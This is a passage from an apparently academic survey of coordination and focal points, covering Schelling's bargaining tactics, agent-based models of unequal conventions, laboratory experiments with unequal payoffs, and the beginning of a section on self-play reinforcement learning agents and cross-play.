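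Precedent is one way to do this. If Ann and Ben met at Grand Central last week, they have a reason to expect to meet there again. Schelling writes in *The strategy of conflict* (1980) that a person can become "trapped in a particular role" because it is the only one that tacit consent can pick out. So if Ben's first concession sets the pattern for 20 meetings, he ends up 10 points worse off than if they had tossed the coin each time.

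Another way is to give up the ability to adapt. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) recalls Schelling's suggestion that a driver can win at Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Schelling credits Arthur Smithies with a bureaucratic version, in which a department spends its annual budget so early that the need for more money becomes irresistible. Only whoever controls the funds can then adapt.

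A player can also gain by making communication worse. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* retells an example from Schelling's book in which two parachutists land in unknown mountains and have to find each other. Each has a map and a radio and knows only their own position. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can send but not receive. He announces where he is and waits, while the other spends two days climbing and crossing streams to reach him.

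The message that brought the second parachutist across the mountains was true. Ann could also truthfully write to Ben that she is already at Grand Central and her phone is about to die. She wants him to know where she is, so the message passes the test for honest talk that Farrell and Rabin's restaurant example suggested. But she gets the larger share by telling the truth when he can no longer bargain.

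These tactics depend on the difference between recognising a focal point and shaping one. A visitor who works out that the town meets at Grand Central makes more meetings succeed, which benefits everyone the visitor meets. If Ann persuades people that Grand Central is the obvious place when they would otherwise have settled on a place together by tossing a coin, she creates no extra meetings and moves 0.5 in payoff from each Ben to each Ann. Shaping can still help both sides when no place would otherwise stand out, since even Ben prefers a custom of meeting at Grand Central to everyone choosing separately at random.

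In a pure coordination game, the difference between reading conventions and shaping them matters little, because neither side minds which option becomes focal. In a battle of the sexes, where each side prefers a different option, knowing what partners find obvious helps an agent do both. The definition of coordination skill covers finding, learning and following conventions, which mostly involves reading them. But an agent that deals with many partners sets precedents with every choice, whether or not it means to, much as a large firm's choice of a technical standard changes what smaller firms expect.

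### How arbitrary labels become unequal conventions

Schelling's commanders face each other once, and each thinks about what the other expects. Conventions can also grow out of thousands of encounters without anyone intending the result. The economist H. Peyton Young modelled this for bargaining in 1993. Members of two populations meet in pairs, look at a sample of past demands and, apart from occasional mistakes, make the demand that would do best against that sample. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) builds on this model to study how classes could arise in a society that starts without any. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses similar models to explain discrimination and the division of labour.

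The models use a *demand game*. In the version in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022), two players divide a resource worth 10, and each demands 3, 5 or 7. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

| Demand game | Ben: 3 | Ben: 5 | Ben: 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Ann: 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
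| **Ann: 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If neither player randomises, the game has three equilibria, each of which uses up the resource exactly: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. Unlike the battle of the sexes, this game includes an equal division, so one might expect a population to settle on it.

Axtell and colleagues simulated agents that remember the demands of a fixed number of recent opponents. Each agent assumes that its next opponent will make each demand with the same frequency as in its memory, and chooses the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability, it demands at random instead. In O'Connor's units, a demand of 3 always earns 3. If 7s make up a fraction h of an agent's memory, a demand of 5 earns 5(1 − h) on average, based on that memory, and a demand of 7 earns 7 times the fraction of 3s. An agent therefore expects to earn more by demanding 3 than 5 when 7s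 make up more than 40% of its memory.

When all the agents look alike, the population settles near one of two states. In one, everyone demands 5, having learned to expect 5 from others. Axtell and colleagues call the other state fractious, because some agents demand 7 and others 3, and a pair's demands often add up to too much or too little. If 3/7 of the agents demand 3 and the rest demand 7, both demands earn an average of 3, so no agent has a reason to change, even though all would earn 5 under the equal division. A stable 7–3 division is impossible because two strangers who look alike can't tell which of them should get the 7.

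Axtell and colleagues then gave every agent a tag, dark or light. The tag was unrelated to an agent's abilities or preferences, but agents could see it, and they remembered dark and light opponents separately. An unequal convention can now develop as follows.

1. Early demands are haphazard, and by chance some light agents meet several dark agents who demand 7.
2. Once 7s fill more than 40% of a light agent's memory of dark opponents, and 3s are rare in it, the agent starts to demand 3 from dark agents. It can go on demanding 5 from other light agents.
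3. Dark agents now meet more light agents who ask for 3. If more than 5/7 of a dark agent's light opponents demanded 3 and the rest demanded 5, it earns more by demanding 7 than by demanding 5.
4. As more dark agents demand 7, more light agents learn to expect it and ask for 3, until nearly every mixed pair divides the resource 7–3.

At that point no agent can do better by changing alone. A light agent that asks a dark one for 5 gets nothing, and a dark agent that asks for 5 gives up 2. In one simulation with 50 agents of each tag, this convention took 225 periods to form, and agents still shared equally with others of their own tag. In another, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and took the larger share from light agents, who were in a fractious state with one another. In other runs, all the agents ended up dividing equally. The agents followed the same rules in every run,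 and the outcomes differed because of starting conditions and chance.

Tags help a mixed pair coordinate by giving the two agents a way to decide who takes which role. The benefit is clearest when they must take different roles to succeed. Suppose a job needs one agent in each of two roles, worth 3 and 2, and both get nothing if they choose the same role. Strangers without tags face the same calculation as Ann and Ben without a convention, so they succeed 48% of the time and average 1.2. If everyone knows that dark agents take the better role in mixed pairs, those pairs always succeed, and even the light agents get 2. A visible tag works like the shared coin, except that it favours the same group every time.

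O'Connor uses models of this kind to explain how a gendered division of labour could arise. Groups that use gender to decide who takes which role coordinate successfully more often, so the practice spreads. If one role is better than the other, one gender can end up with a lasting advantage.

Ben gains something from coordination in the battle of the sexes, but the disadvantaged group in the demand game gains nothing. Light agents earn 3 from dark agents under the 7–3 convention, the same as they would have earned in the fractious mixture. The convention ends the waste, but all of the benefit goes to the dark agents.

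Equality does better in the long run. Axtell and colleagues show that equal division is *stochastically stable* when memories are long enough and the population is large compared with them. This means that as random demands become rarer, the society spends almost all of its time at equal division. But reaching it can take so long that an unequal convention outlasts everyone who lives under it. An unlabelled population of just 10 agents, with memories of 13 encounters and a 10% rate of random demands, took more than 100,000 periods on average to leave the fractious state. Departures from the class-like state were so rare, even with 10 agents of each tag and shorter memories, that the researchers did not attempt to study them systematically.

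### Memory, fallback and the size of a group

Some agents in these models change their behaviour less readily than others, which has similar results to stubbornness, though they don't choose it. An agent that remembers only two opponents, one who demanded 5 and one who demanded 7, will ask for 3 next time. If an agent remembers ten opponents who all demanded 5 or 7, it clearly does better by asking for 3 only when at least five of them demanded 7. Young proved that, in his model, a group with shorter memories does worse in the stochastically stable division. As O'Connor describes the result, groups with longer memories are less likely to react to the other side's mistakes. When memory length varies within a group, the member with the shortest memory determines how the whole group fares.

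A good fallback also makes an agent less likely to give way. Suppose that dark agents get 2 instead of 0 when demands are incompatible. If a share h of its opponents demand 7, a dark agent that demands 5 now earns 5 − 3h on average. It gives way only if more than two-thirds of its opponents have demanded 7, compared with two-fifths before. O'Connor reports that groups with better fallbacks usually end up with the larger share in such models. A whole group can benefit even if only some of its members have the better fallback. For example, if a few men get their way by violence, women who have learned to give way to them may also give way to other men. The advantage can also grow over time if a larger share improves the group's later fallback.

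Group size can have a similar effect. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, simulated two groups playing a demand game in which each player demands 4, 5 or 6. Strategies that earned more than their group's average became more common. When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of runs ended with an equal split, and the remaining runs favoured each group equally often. When one group made up 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with the minority demanding 4 and the majority demanding 6, and fewer than 7% ended the other way round.

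This happens because minority members meet the other group more often than majority members do. If a minority makes up 20% of a population that mixes at random, its members meet the majority in 80% of their encounters, while majority members meet the minority in only 20% of theirs. Minority members therefore have much more to gain from learning how to deal with the other group, and they learn faster. Against an opponent who picks among the three demands at random, asking for 4 earns 4 on average, asking for 5 earns about 3.3 and asking for 6 earns 2. The minority quickly learns to ask for 4, and the majority slowly learns that it can ask for 6. Bruner calls this the *cultural Red King effect*, after a similar effect in biology in which slow evolution is an advantage.

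Fast learning can also be an advantage, as Bruner found in a battle of the sexes. When the minority made up 5% of the population, more than 64% of runs led to meetings at the minority's preferred place. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, a player whose partner chooses at random earns an average of 1.5 at their favourite place and 1 at the other. The group that learns faster therefore settles on its favourite first, and the slower group has to adapt.

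These two results qualify the lesson of the Chicken table. A flexible Ben loses there because he waits to see what Ann will do and then follows. The minority in Bruner's battle of the sexes also responds quickly, but the majority has not yet settled on anything, so the minority's early choice works as a commitment. Whether flexibility is a weakness depends on when a player adapts and what the other side is doing at that moment, and an agent's general readiness to adapt determines neither.

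### Objections to the models

The minority effect depends on details that are hard to observe. Bruner found no such effect when the same proportion of each group revised its behaviour each period, because the two groups then adapt equally fast. O'Connor did find it in simulations where individual agents choose the best reply to the encounters they remember. Minority agents collect memories of the other group more quickly, so they adapt faster. But the effect reversed in her simulations when the low demand was 1 or 2 out of 10, because giving way then earns too little to attract agents at the start. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) similarly reports that majorities gain when conflict is damaging and minorities gain when it is not.

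Several additions that make the agents more like people restore the majority's advantage. Risk-averse agents prefer a small but certain share, so a minority made up of them gives way sooner. In one of the 2017 simulations, O'Connor had some agents make a high demand the first time they met anyone from the other group. As she made this more common, the proportion of runs in which a 90% majority ended up with the larger share rose from 20% to about 85%. These results suggest that minorities are fairly likely to be disadvantaged where people are already poor or suspicious of each other, though she assumed both conditions in her models rather than observing them.

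The long-run results also depend on how agents depart from their usual behaviour. Axtell and colleagues assume that mistakes are equally likely to go in any direction, but people often break with a custom in the hope of getting more. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, allow only departures towards outcomes the player would prefer, and find that this can change which convention is stochastically stable. A proof that equality prevails in the long run therefore holds only for certain kinds of mistake.

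All of the models with unequal groups need labels that people can recognise and can't easily change. In Bruner's model, a minority that made up a quarter of the population was at a disadvantage only if agents identified each other's group correctly more than 95% of the time. With less accurate recognition, an equal split became overwhelmingly likely. O'Connor describes work by Popa and colleagues in which unequal conventions broke down when agents could change their labels, because those on the losing side joined the other group. An agent that recognises labels poorly is worse at coordinating in some games, but it is also harder to use for discrimination.

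Critics and defenders disagree about how much such models explain. *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games* (2019) attributes to O'Connor and her collaborators the overall thesis that the minority effect explains the development of white supremacy. Bruner argues only that group size alone could put a minority at a disadvantage, and expressly does not claim that it accounts for most real cases. O'Connor acknowledges that models in which agents bargain freely leave out the conquest, enslavement and killing that produced many unequal arrangements. She thinks the models show that stable inequality does not require coercion or prejudice, though both may have been decisive in history.

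This weaker conclusion is enough for judging the safety of coordination skill. The agents in the simplest models neither lie nor threaten, and all are good at learning what others will do. A few early coincidences can still give one group more than twice as much as the other in every mixed encounter. The direction of the minority effect helps predict which group will lose, but the 7–3 convention can arise between groups of equal size.

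The agents' simplicity is a more serious difficulty. They have no sense of fairness, while O'Connor notes that people in laboratory demand games almost always choose the equal split. They also never act together. Each light agent asks for 3 because that is the best reply to what it has seen, and doesn't consider what would happen if many light agents refused at once.

In the demand game, such a refusal works only if enough light agents join it. Dark agents earn 7 from each light agent who asks for 3 and nothing from one who asks for 5, so they do better to ask for 5 themselves once more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the light agents they meet ask for 5. Until dark agents adapt, each light agent who asks for 5 gets 0 instead of 3 in every encounter with them, so a few who try it alone only lose. This is why O'Connor expects little from moral education or anti-bias training that leaves behaviour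 unchanged, and more from giving disadvantaged groups places where they can communicate and coordinate. Light agents would need coordination skill to escape the convention, because they must agree on when to start and what to demand.

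## Experiments with people: equal and unequal payoffs

Economists have used laboratory games to test how well strangers match their choices, and whether they still do so when matching pays one of them more than the other. In most of these games, the players cannot talk, play together only once, and never learn who their partner was.

### Matching when payoffs are equal

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, turned Schelling's informal questionnaire into a controlled experiment. They gave two groups the same tasks, such as naming a colour or writing down a number. People in one group could give any answer they liked, while people in the other earned money if their answer matched an unknown partner's. The comparison is needed because people can match without any skill at coordination. If most people like blue, they will often match on blue without thinking about each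 other. The people who were trying to match agreed much more often, and the difference between the groups measures what coordination skill adds.

Mehta and colleagues say an option has *primary salience* for Ann if it comes to her mind first. It has *secondary salience* if she chooses it because she expects it to come to Ben's mind first. They use *Schelling salience* only for an option picked out by a rule that would bring both players success if both followed it.

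Two theories of how people find focal points build on these distinctions. *Level-k reasoning* begins with an imagined level-0 player, who picks whatever appeals without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, which is closely related, players expect to meet a mixture of lower levels. In *team reasoning*, Ann looks for the rule that would give her and Ben the best result if both followed it, and then does her part, without first predicting what Ben will do.

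The theories often lead to the same choice, so experimenters need tasks where they lead to different ones. Suppose that Ann and Ben are trying to pick the same place from three famous hotels and a bus shelter, and that people choosing for themselves would pick each hotel 30% of the time and the shelter 10%. A level-1 player picks a hotel, because the other player is more likely to be at any given hotel than at the shelter, and players at higher levels do the same. But they have no reason to favor one hotel over another, so they match about one time in three. A team reasoner notices that the shelter is the only option of its kind and picks it. If both players do this, they match every time.

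Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the theories against each other by giving people the same sets of options under different instructions. Some had to pick an option, others had to guess what the pickers had chosen, and others had to coordinate with someone who was also trying to coordinate. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, the coordinators should choose much as the guessers do. In the hotel example, both groups would choose hotels, with a coordination index of about a third, while team reasoners told to coordinate would choose the shelter, pushing the index towards 1. The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People evidently have more than one way of finding a focal point, and which one they use can change with the task.

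People sometimes miss a good focal point. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) found across several games that players readily coordinated on a distinct option when none of the options was prominent, but not when some were. People choosing where to meet might therefore overlook the bus shelter if the other options are famous hotels. An agent that copied human choices would make the same mistake.

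### What ten cents did to a focal point

Schelling expected focal points to work even when they favour one side, because a smaller share is better than none. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* by changing the payoffs while keeping the labels the same.

One of their games asked people to imagine being matched with a student at the University of Chicago. Each player could go to the Sears Tower, then the tallest building in the city, or to the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, both received $100 if they met at either place. In the unequal version, meeting at the Sears Tower gave Player 1 $100 and Player 2 $110, and meeting at the AT&T Building reversed these amounts. The instructions, which Crawford and colleagues published in an appendix, show that the money was imaginary, so players lost nothing by answering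 carelessly or generously.

They also ran classroom games for real money with duller labels, X and Y. Players earned nothing unless they chose the same label. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, according to the 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues, so two players drawn at random would have matched 64% of the time. In the unequal versions, matching on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 slightly or much more, depending on the version, and matching on Y reversed the amounts.

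| Payoffs for a match | Share choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make the players do worse than two people tossing coins.

Players in the two roles must have favoured different options for the matching rate to fall so low. If there were equal numbers in each role, a 38% chance of matching and a 52% share for X imply that about 77% of Player 1s chose X, but only about 27% of Player 2s. Most players in each role chose the option that paid their partner the extra ten cents, so they usually failed to match. When the extra payment was a dollar, the pattern reversed. Only 33% of Player 1s chose X, against 61% of Player 2s, so most players in each role chose the option that paid themselves more, and they still failed to match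 more often than not.

### How level-k reasoning explains the collapse

Crawford and colleagues explain this reversal with a version of level-k reasoning in which the imagined level-0 player leans towards money. Suppose that this player chooses the option that pays them more with some probability p above 1/2. Let S be the smaller payoff from a match and L the larger. A level-1 Player 1 then expects Player 2 to choose X with probability p, and compares

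$$pS \ \text{(from X)} \quad\text{with}\quad (1-p)L \ \text{(from Y)}$$

X is better if p is above L/(L + S). The threshold is about 0.505 when the larger payoff is $5.10, 0.545 when it is $6 and 0.667 when it is $10. If p is 0.52, a level-1 player gives way when the payoffs differ by ten cents but holds out when they differ by a dollar. Player 2 makes the same calculation about Y, so two level-1 players never match, because they either both give way or both hold out. Players match only if their levels differ. For example, a level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to give way when the difference is ten cents, and so chooses the option that pays more.

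That comparison doesn't involve the label, which matters in this model only when the payoffs are exactly equal. The level-0 player then chooses X only because it stands out, level 1 follows level 0, level 2 follows level 1, and everyone matches. If the payoffs differed by even one cent, the label would have no effect.

The model fits the reversal between ten cents and a dollar only if most players are at level 1 and p is between 0.505 and 0.545, a narrow range that nobody could have predicted. The model also fails in some games with three options. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) describes two such games, which Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden ran without salient labels. In one, players could match on payoffs of (10, 9), (9, 10) or (9, 8). Only (9, 8) has no mirror image, so both players could be sure of meeting there, while guessing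 between the other two would give them an average of 4.75 each. Only 5.6% chose (9, 8). In the other game, that option paid (9, 9) instead, and 69% chose it, although the level-k model implies that nobody above level 0 should.

One extra unit for one player turned an option that almost everybody ignored into the one most people chose. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) conclude that people find it easier to reason as a team when the option that is best for the team is also more equal than the rest, and harder when another option would leave both players better off, as (10, 9) does compared with (9, 8). Van Elten and Penczynski investigated players' reasoning directly and, according to Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, found that level-k reasoning was more common in battle of the sexes games and team reasoning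 in pure coordination games.

This is a problem for any general claim about coordination skill. The same person may use one method when payoffs are equal and another when a dollar is in dispute, and a high score in the first kind of game is a poor guide to performance in the second.

### Raising the stakes

Perhaps players would concentrate on matching if more money were at stake. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested this on 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student received an envelope with two slips of paper, marked A and B, and put one into a second envelope. They played once, for about 50 pence, £5 or £15. Forty-eight students played each of the six versions.

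When payoffs were equal, 85% chose A at the low stakes, 83% at the medium stakes and 98% at the high stakes. The chance that two of them would match was 75%, 72% and 96%, respectively. A larger prize made a match more likely, at least between £5 and £15.

In the unequal games, matching on A paid Player 1 £5 and Player 2 £6, and matching on B reversed these amounts. Games with other stakes kept the same proportions. Players chose A about as often as B, and the chance of matching stayed at 50% whatever the stakes. Fifteen pounds was a good reward for a session of about 25 minutes, so boredom is unlikely to explain why players matched no more often than chance.

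Tripling the payoffs also triples the amount in dispute, from £1 to £3, which complicates the comparison. Parravano and Poulsen note that a game with payoffs of £15 and £16 would separate the two changes. Their samples are also small, with only 24 people in each role. But across the three unequal games, 70 of 144 students chose A, compared with 128 of 144 in the equal games, and a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

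The label failed in their experiment too, but the choices followed a different pattern. In the £5 and £6 game, half of Player 1s and 42% of Player 2s chose A, so neither role showed the lean towards its own payoff that appeared in the American classroom. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal payoffs lead people to think more as individuals. Players may then stop noticing the label, or notice it but no longer trust their partner to act on it.

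### What each player earned

The table gives average earnings to the nearest ten cents or ten pence. They are calculated from the choices in these experiments, assuming that any Player 1 is equally likely to meet any Player 2. In every unequal game, the salient label, X or A, favours Player 2. For the games with $5.10 and $10, each role's choices are inferred from the overall rates, as above.

| Game and payoffs for a match | Player 1 (disfavoured by the label) | Player 2 (favoured by the label) | Total | Total if both always followed the label |
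|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y: $5, $5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| X or Y: $5, $5.10 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| X or Y: $5, $6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 11.0 |
| X or Y: $5, $10 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| A or B: £5, £5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| A or B: £5, £6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| A or B: £15, £15 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| A or B: £15, £18 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 33.0 |

The favoured players did not benefit from being favoured, and in some games they earned slightly less than their partners. Nearly all the lost money went to neither player. In Parravano and Poulsen's medium-stakes game, unequal payoffs offered each pair £1 more in total than equal payoffs did, but the average pair took home £1.70 less.

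In two of the games, players earned less on average than they could have guaranteed themselves by randomising, as Ann and Ben could in their battle of the sexes. In the game with $5.10, they earned $1.90 but could have guaranteed themselves about $2.52. In the game with $6, they earned about $2.50 but could have guaranteed themselves about $2.73.

If everyone had followed the label in the $6 game, Player 1 would have earned $5 instead of $2.60, so Schelling's advice to accept the smaller share was sound for the group. It was also sound for an individual Player 1, who would have earned $3.05 on average by always choosing X (61% of $5) but only $2.34 by always choosing Y (39% of $6). An individual Player 2, however, would have earned more by not following the label, averaging $3.35 by always choosing Y but only $1.98 by always choosing X (33% of $6).

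By the same calculation, holding out would have earned more than giving way when $10 was at stake. Player 1 would have earned about $4.00 by always holding out and $3.00 by always giving way, and Player 2 about $3.60 and $3.20. This agrees with the earlier calculation that when payoffs are more unequal, a player can justify holding out with less confidence that the partner will give way. A skilled agent that knew how these students behave would have given way over a dollar and held out over five. By holding out, it would have exploited the students who yielded, and it would have needed only an accurate forecast of their choices to do so.

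Unequal payoffs can make coordination harder even when they leave nobody worse off. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes a game, run by Bett and colleagues, in which two players could match on either 7 for Player 1 and 6 for Player 2, or 6 each. In both roles, 40% of people chose the equal payoffs and 60% the unequal ones. At those rates, two players match only 52% of the time. Player 1 averages about 3.5 and Player 2 about 3.1, whereas both would get at least 6 if everyone chose the same option.

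### Cues about roles

A label such as X doesn't indicate which player should get which payoff. In games with a conflict of interest, cues that distinguish the players themselves have worked better, though they tend to help one side much more than the other.

In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993), a match paid 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. In the basic game, pairs reached the outcome that favoured one player, Row, only 19% of the time. When Row moved first, the rate rose to 62%, even though the other player wasn't told what Row had chosen. In other versions of the game, the rate was 63% when Row had an outside option worth 100 to each player, which Row had no reason to take, and 96% when Row sent a non-binding message.

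Each player in this game could guarantee an average of 150 points by randomising. When pairs met at Row's favourite 96% of the time, Row averaged at least 576 points and Column at least 192, so both beat the guarantee, Row by ten times as much. When the rate was 62%, those meetings earned Column an average of 124 points a game. Column would then have done better to ignore the cue and randomise, unless pairs also met fairly often at Column's own favourite. For a disfavoured player, following a convention beats the guarantee only if the convention works more than L/(L + S) of the time, here 75%. An imperfect convention can thus leave the disfavoured side worse off than having none. This possibility did not arise in the earlier comparison because everybody there followed the custom.

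Gender can serve as a cue of the same kind, as in O'Connor's models. Holm (2000) told players in Sweden whether their partner was male or female. Both men and women insisted on their own favourite more often when their partner was a woman, and players matched more often than they would have by randomising. This pattern favours the man in a mixed pair, but makes two women less likely to match because both tend to insist on their own favourite. Isoni and colleagues report in their review that a similar study in the United States found the effect for women but not for men. They also point out that Holm used people's real gender, so the players may have been acting on their attitudes to women, and not simply using a label to decide who gives way.

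People do not always use the advantage a cue gives them. In another experiment, from 1992, Mehta and colleagues dealt two players four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, which the players divided in a demand game. A player who contributed three aces might feel entitled to £7.50. When each player held two aces, 95% of players demanded £5.

When one player had one ace and the other had three, about half of the players in each role still asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, but just 12% of those with three asked for £7.50. If demands in the two roles were independent, only about 4% of these pairs settled on the division that the cards suggested. In about 17%, the player with one ace asked for £2.50 and the other asked for £5, which left £2.50 unclaimed. The cards led more people to accept less than to demand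 more, so the results only partly support Schelling's theory.

### The bargaining table

In 2013, Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui designed a game that looks more like dividing property. Two players see a table with a base for each of them and valuable discs between the bases. Each privately claims the discs they want. If they claim no disc in common, each earns the value of the discs they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

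Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues describe a later version in which the table is a nine-by-nine grid with two discs. Suppose one disc is worth £11 to whoever takes it and the other £10. If the £11 disc is nearer to Ann's base and the £10 disc is nearer to Ben's, the obvious rule is that each player takes the nearer disc. Ben would prefer Ann's disc, but if they both claim it, he gets nothing. For comparison, the researchers also placed each disc equally far from the two bases, so that the positions offered little help.

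In the 2013 experiment, players agreed significantly more often when position gave such a cue than when it didn't, even when their interests conflicted. But for any given cue, conflict still reduced agreement. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2021), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, judge this reduction to be smaller than in the games with X and Y. The player near the more valuable disc gains most from using closeness as the cue, but the other player also does better than with no usable cue if closeness prevents enough clashes.

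Several differences might explain why position still helps players coordinate when their interests conflict, while a letter doesn't. A disc on Ben's side of the table may seem to belong to him, whereas nobody feels entitled to an X. Position also assigns a different object to each player, as the tags in the models did, while a letter picks out one option for both. And the classroom instructions printed the payoffs beside each choice, so a player about to circle X read "$5 for Player 1 & $6 for Player 2" on the same line, which would draw attention to the conflict. The experiments differ in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from them which one matters most.

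### Attempts to take attention off the conflict

Outside the laboratory, Ann seldom knows exactly what a meeting is worth to Ben. If conflict makes people match less often by distracting them, players who know less about each other's payoffs might match more often. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues tested this using the bargaining table. In one condition, both players knew all the values. In another, each knew only their own, so neither could tell whether they wanted the same disc or different ones. In a third, neither knew any of the exact values.

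Players who know only their own values have strong reason to ignore them. Suppose a disc is worth either £10 or £11 to each player, and the two prefer the same disc half the time. If both always take the nearer disc, each averages £10.50. If both go after their own £11 disc, they choose different discs and earn nothing half the time, so each averages £5.50. Yet players still let their own values influence their choices. They agreed, if anything, less often than players who could see that their preferences conflicted. When players knew none of the values, the discs' positions helped them more, but they still agreed less often than in pure coordination games with full information.

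Information can also change who benefits. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, summarised in the review by Isoni and colleagues, two players bargained over 100 lottery tickets, and each could win a prize of a different size. When the player with the smaller prize did not know both prizes, agreements tended towards 50 tickets each. When that player did know, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, an equal split of the tickets gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a split of 20 tickets to 80 gives $4 each. The player with the smaller prize gains $1.50, the other loses $6, and the total falls from $12.50 to $8. An equal split is about as strong a focal point as bargaining offers, but the players still have to decide whether to equalise tickets or expected winnings.

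Another approach is to keep the payoffs the same but present them differently. For example, payoffs of £6 and £5 can be shown as £5 for each player plus a £1 bonus for one. Penczynski and colleagues (2021) split payoffs into parts to draw attention to the common interest. Players matched more often when the shared part was very prominent, but Rojo Arjona and colleagues report that the conflict still harmed coordination.

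Rojo Arjona and colleagues had more success by making the focal point more noticeable. They used a game from the 2008 experiments in which two players each choose a slice of a pie, and made one slice red and the rest white. The pies had two, three, seven or eleven slices, and the red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. Of the 308 participants, 210 saw one type of pie throughout, with ten sets of payoffs in random order. In the games closest to a battle of the sexes, red favoured Player 1 by amounts that ranged from 10.1 against 10 to 15 against 6, and one white slice reversed those payoffs.

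Participants chose red significantly more often when the pie had more slices. This also held when their interests conflicted, though the effect was stronger with equal payoffs. The two-slice pie reproduced the familiar failure to coordinate, while the results with eleven slices supported Schelling.

The other 98 participants saw every type of pie, and the effect was stronger. They chose red more often in all the games, even with two slices, and the researchers found little sign of coordination failure in most of the games with a conflict. They earned £9.61 on average, including a £2 fee for taking part, against £7.89 for those who saw only one type. Players may have learned from the eleven-slice pie that red was the way to match, and then applied the rule to pies where it was less obvious. Rojo Arjona and colleagues borrowed this design from research on attention. That research found that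 rats attend more to the sugar and the salt when they alternate between lemon with sugar and lemon with salt than when they taste each mixture in a separate block. Players who repeatedly see the same pie with changing payoffs may likewise attend mostly to the payoffs.

A strong focal point greatly increases the players' total payoff but does not make the split fair. In the eleven-slice pie with payoffs of 15 and 6, Player 1 averages about 1.3 and Player 2 about 0.6 if both guess at random. If both choose red, Player 1 gets 13.7 more than that and Player 2 gets 5.4 more. Whoever painted the slice decided which of them would be Player 1. People will not accept every outcome just because it is marked by a colour. When the options also differed in how equal they were and in their total payoff, adding slices brought no clear improvement except when red was most salient.

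### Students who meet once

The pie players were all students at the University of East Anglia, as were Parravano and Poulsen's, and the early evidence from Crawford and colleagues came from American classrooms. Students who share a campus share many ideas about what stands out, so the match rates for equal payoffs are probably higher than strangers from different countries would achieve. The direction of the bias is harder to judge when payoffs are unequal. A farmer and a landowner dividing a harvest may have firmer expectations about who gives way than two undergraduates do, which would lead to fewer failures to match and a more unequal division.

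People who play only once also cannot do most of what people do about unequal conventions in ordinary life, such as taking turns, building a reputation for holding out, or punishing someone who always takes the better share. They also cannot learn from earlier rounds. Agranov and Schotter (2012) had people play repeatedly against changing strangers, with only coarse information about payoffs, and told them the result after each round. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues report that these players learned to coordinate on the option with the salient label. The low match rates in the single games are therefore best read as evidence about first encounters. A group that plays for long enough may learn to coordinate, and the disfavoured players would then get the smaller share in every round.

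## Experiments with trained agents: conventions learned through self-play

The students in most of these experiments met once and had no chance to practise together. Agents trained by *reinforcement learning* usually practise a great deal. Such an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. In *self-play*, its partners are copies of itself or agents that learn alongside it, and they may play thousands or millions of games together. They become very good at coordinating with each other, but often can't coordinate with anyone else.

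Suppose two agents play Ann and Ben's game with ten meeting places, each worth 1. At first, both choose almost at random. Eventually they happen to meet at the seventh place, and the reward makes each slightly more likely to go there again. That makes another meeting there more likely, and the process repeats until both go there every time. A second pair of agents, trained in the same way, might happen to settle on the fourth place. Each pair scores 1, but if an agent from one pair plays with an agent from the other, both score 0.

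Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call such arbitrary conventions "handshakes". Researchers detect them by measuring *cross-play*, the score agents get with partners from separate training runs. *Zero-shot coordination* is the ability to do well with an unfamiliar partner without practice games. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines it as a problem of pure common interest, so research on it tests coordination skill where the case for its safety is strongest.

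### The lever game and Other-Play

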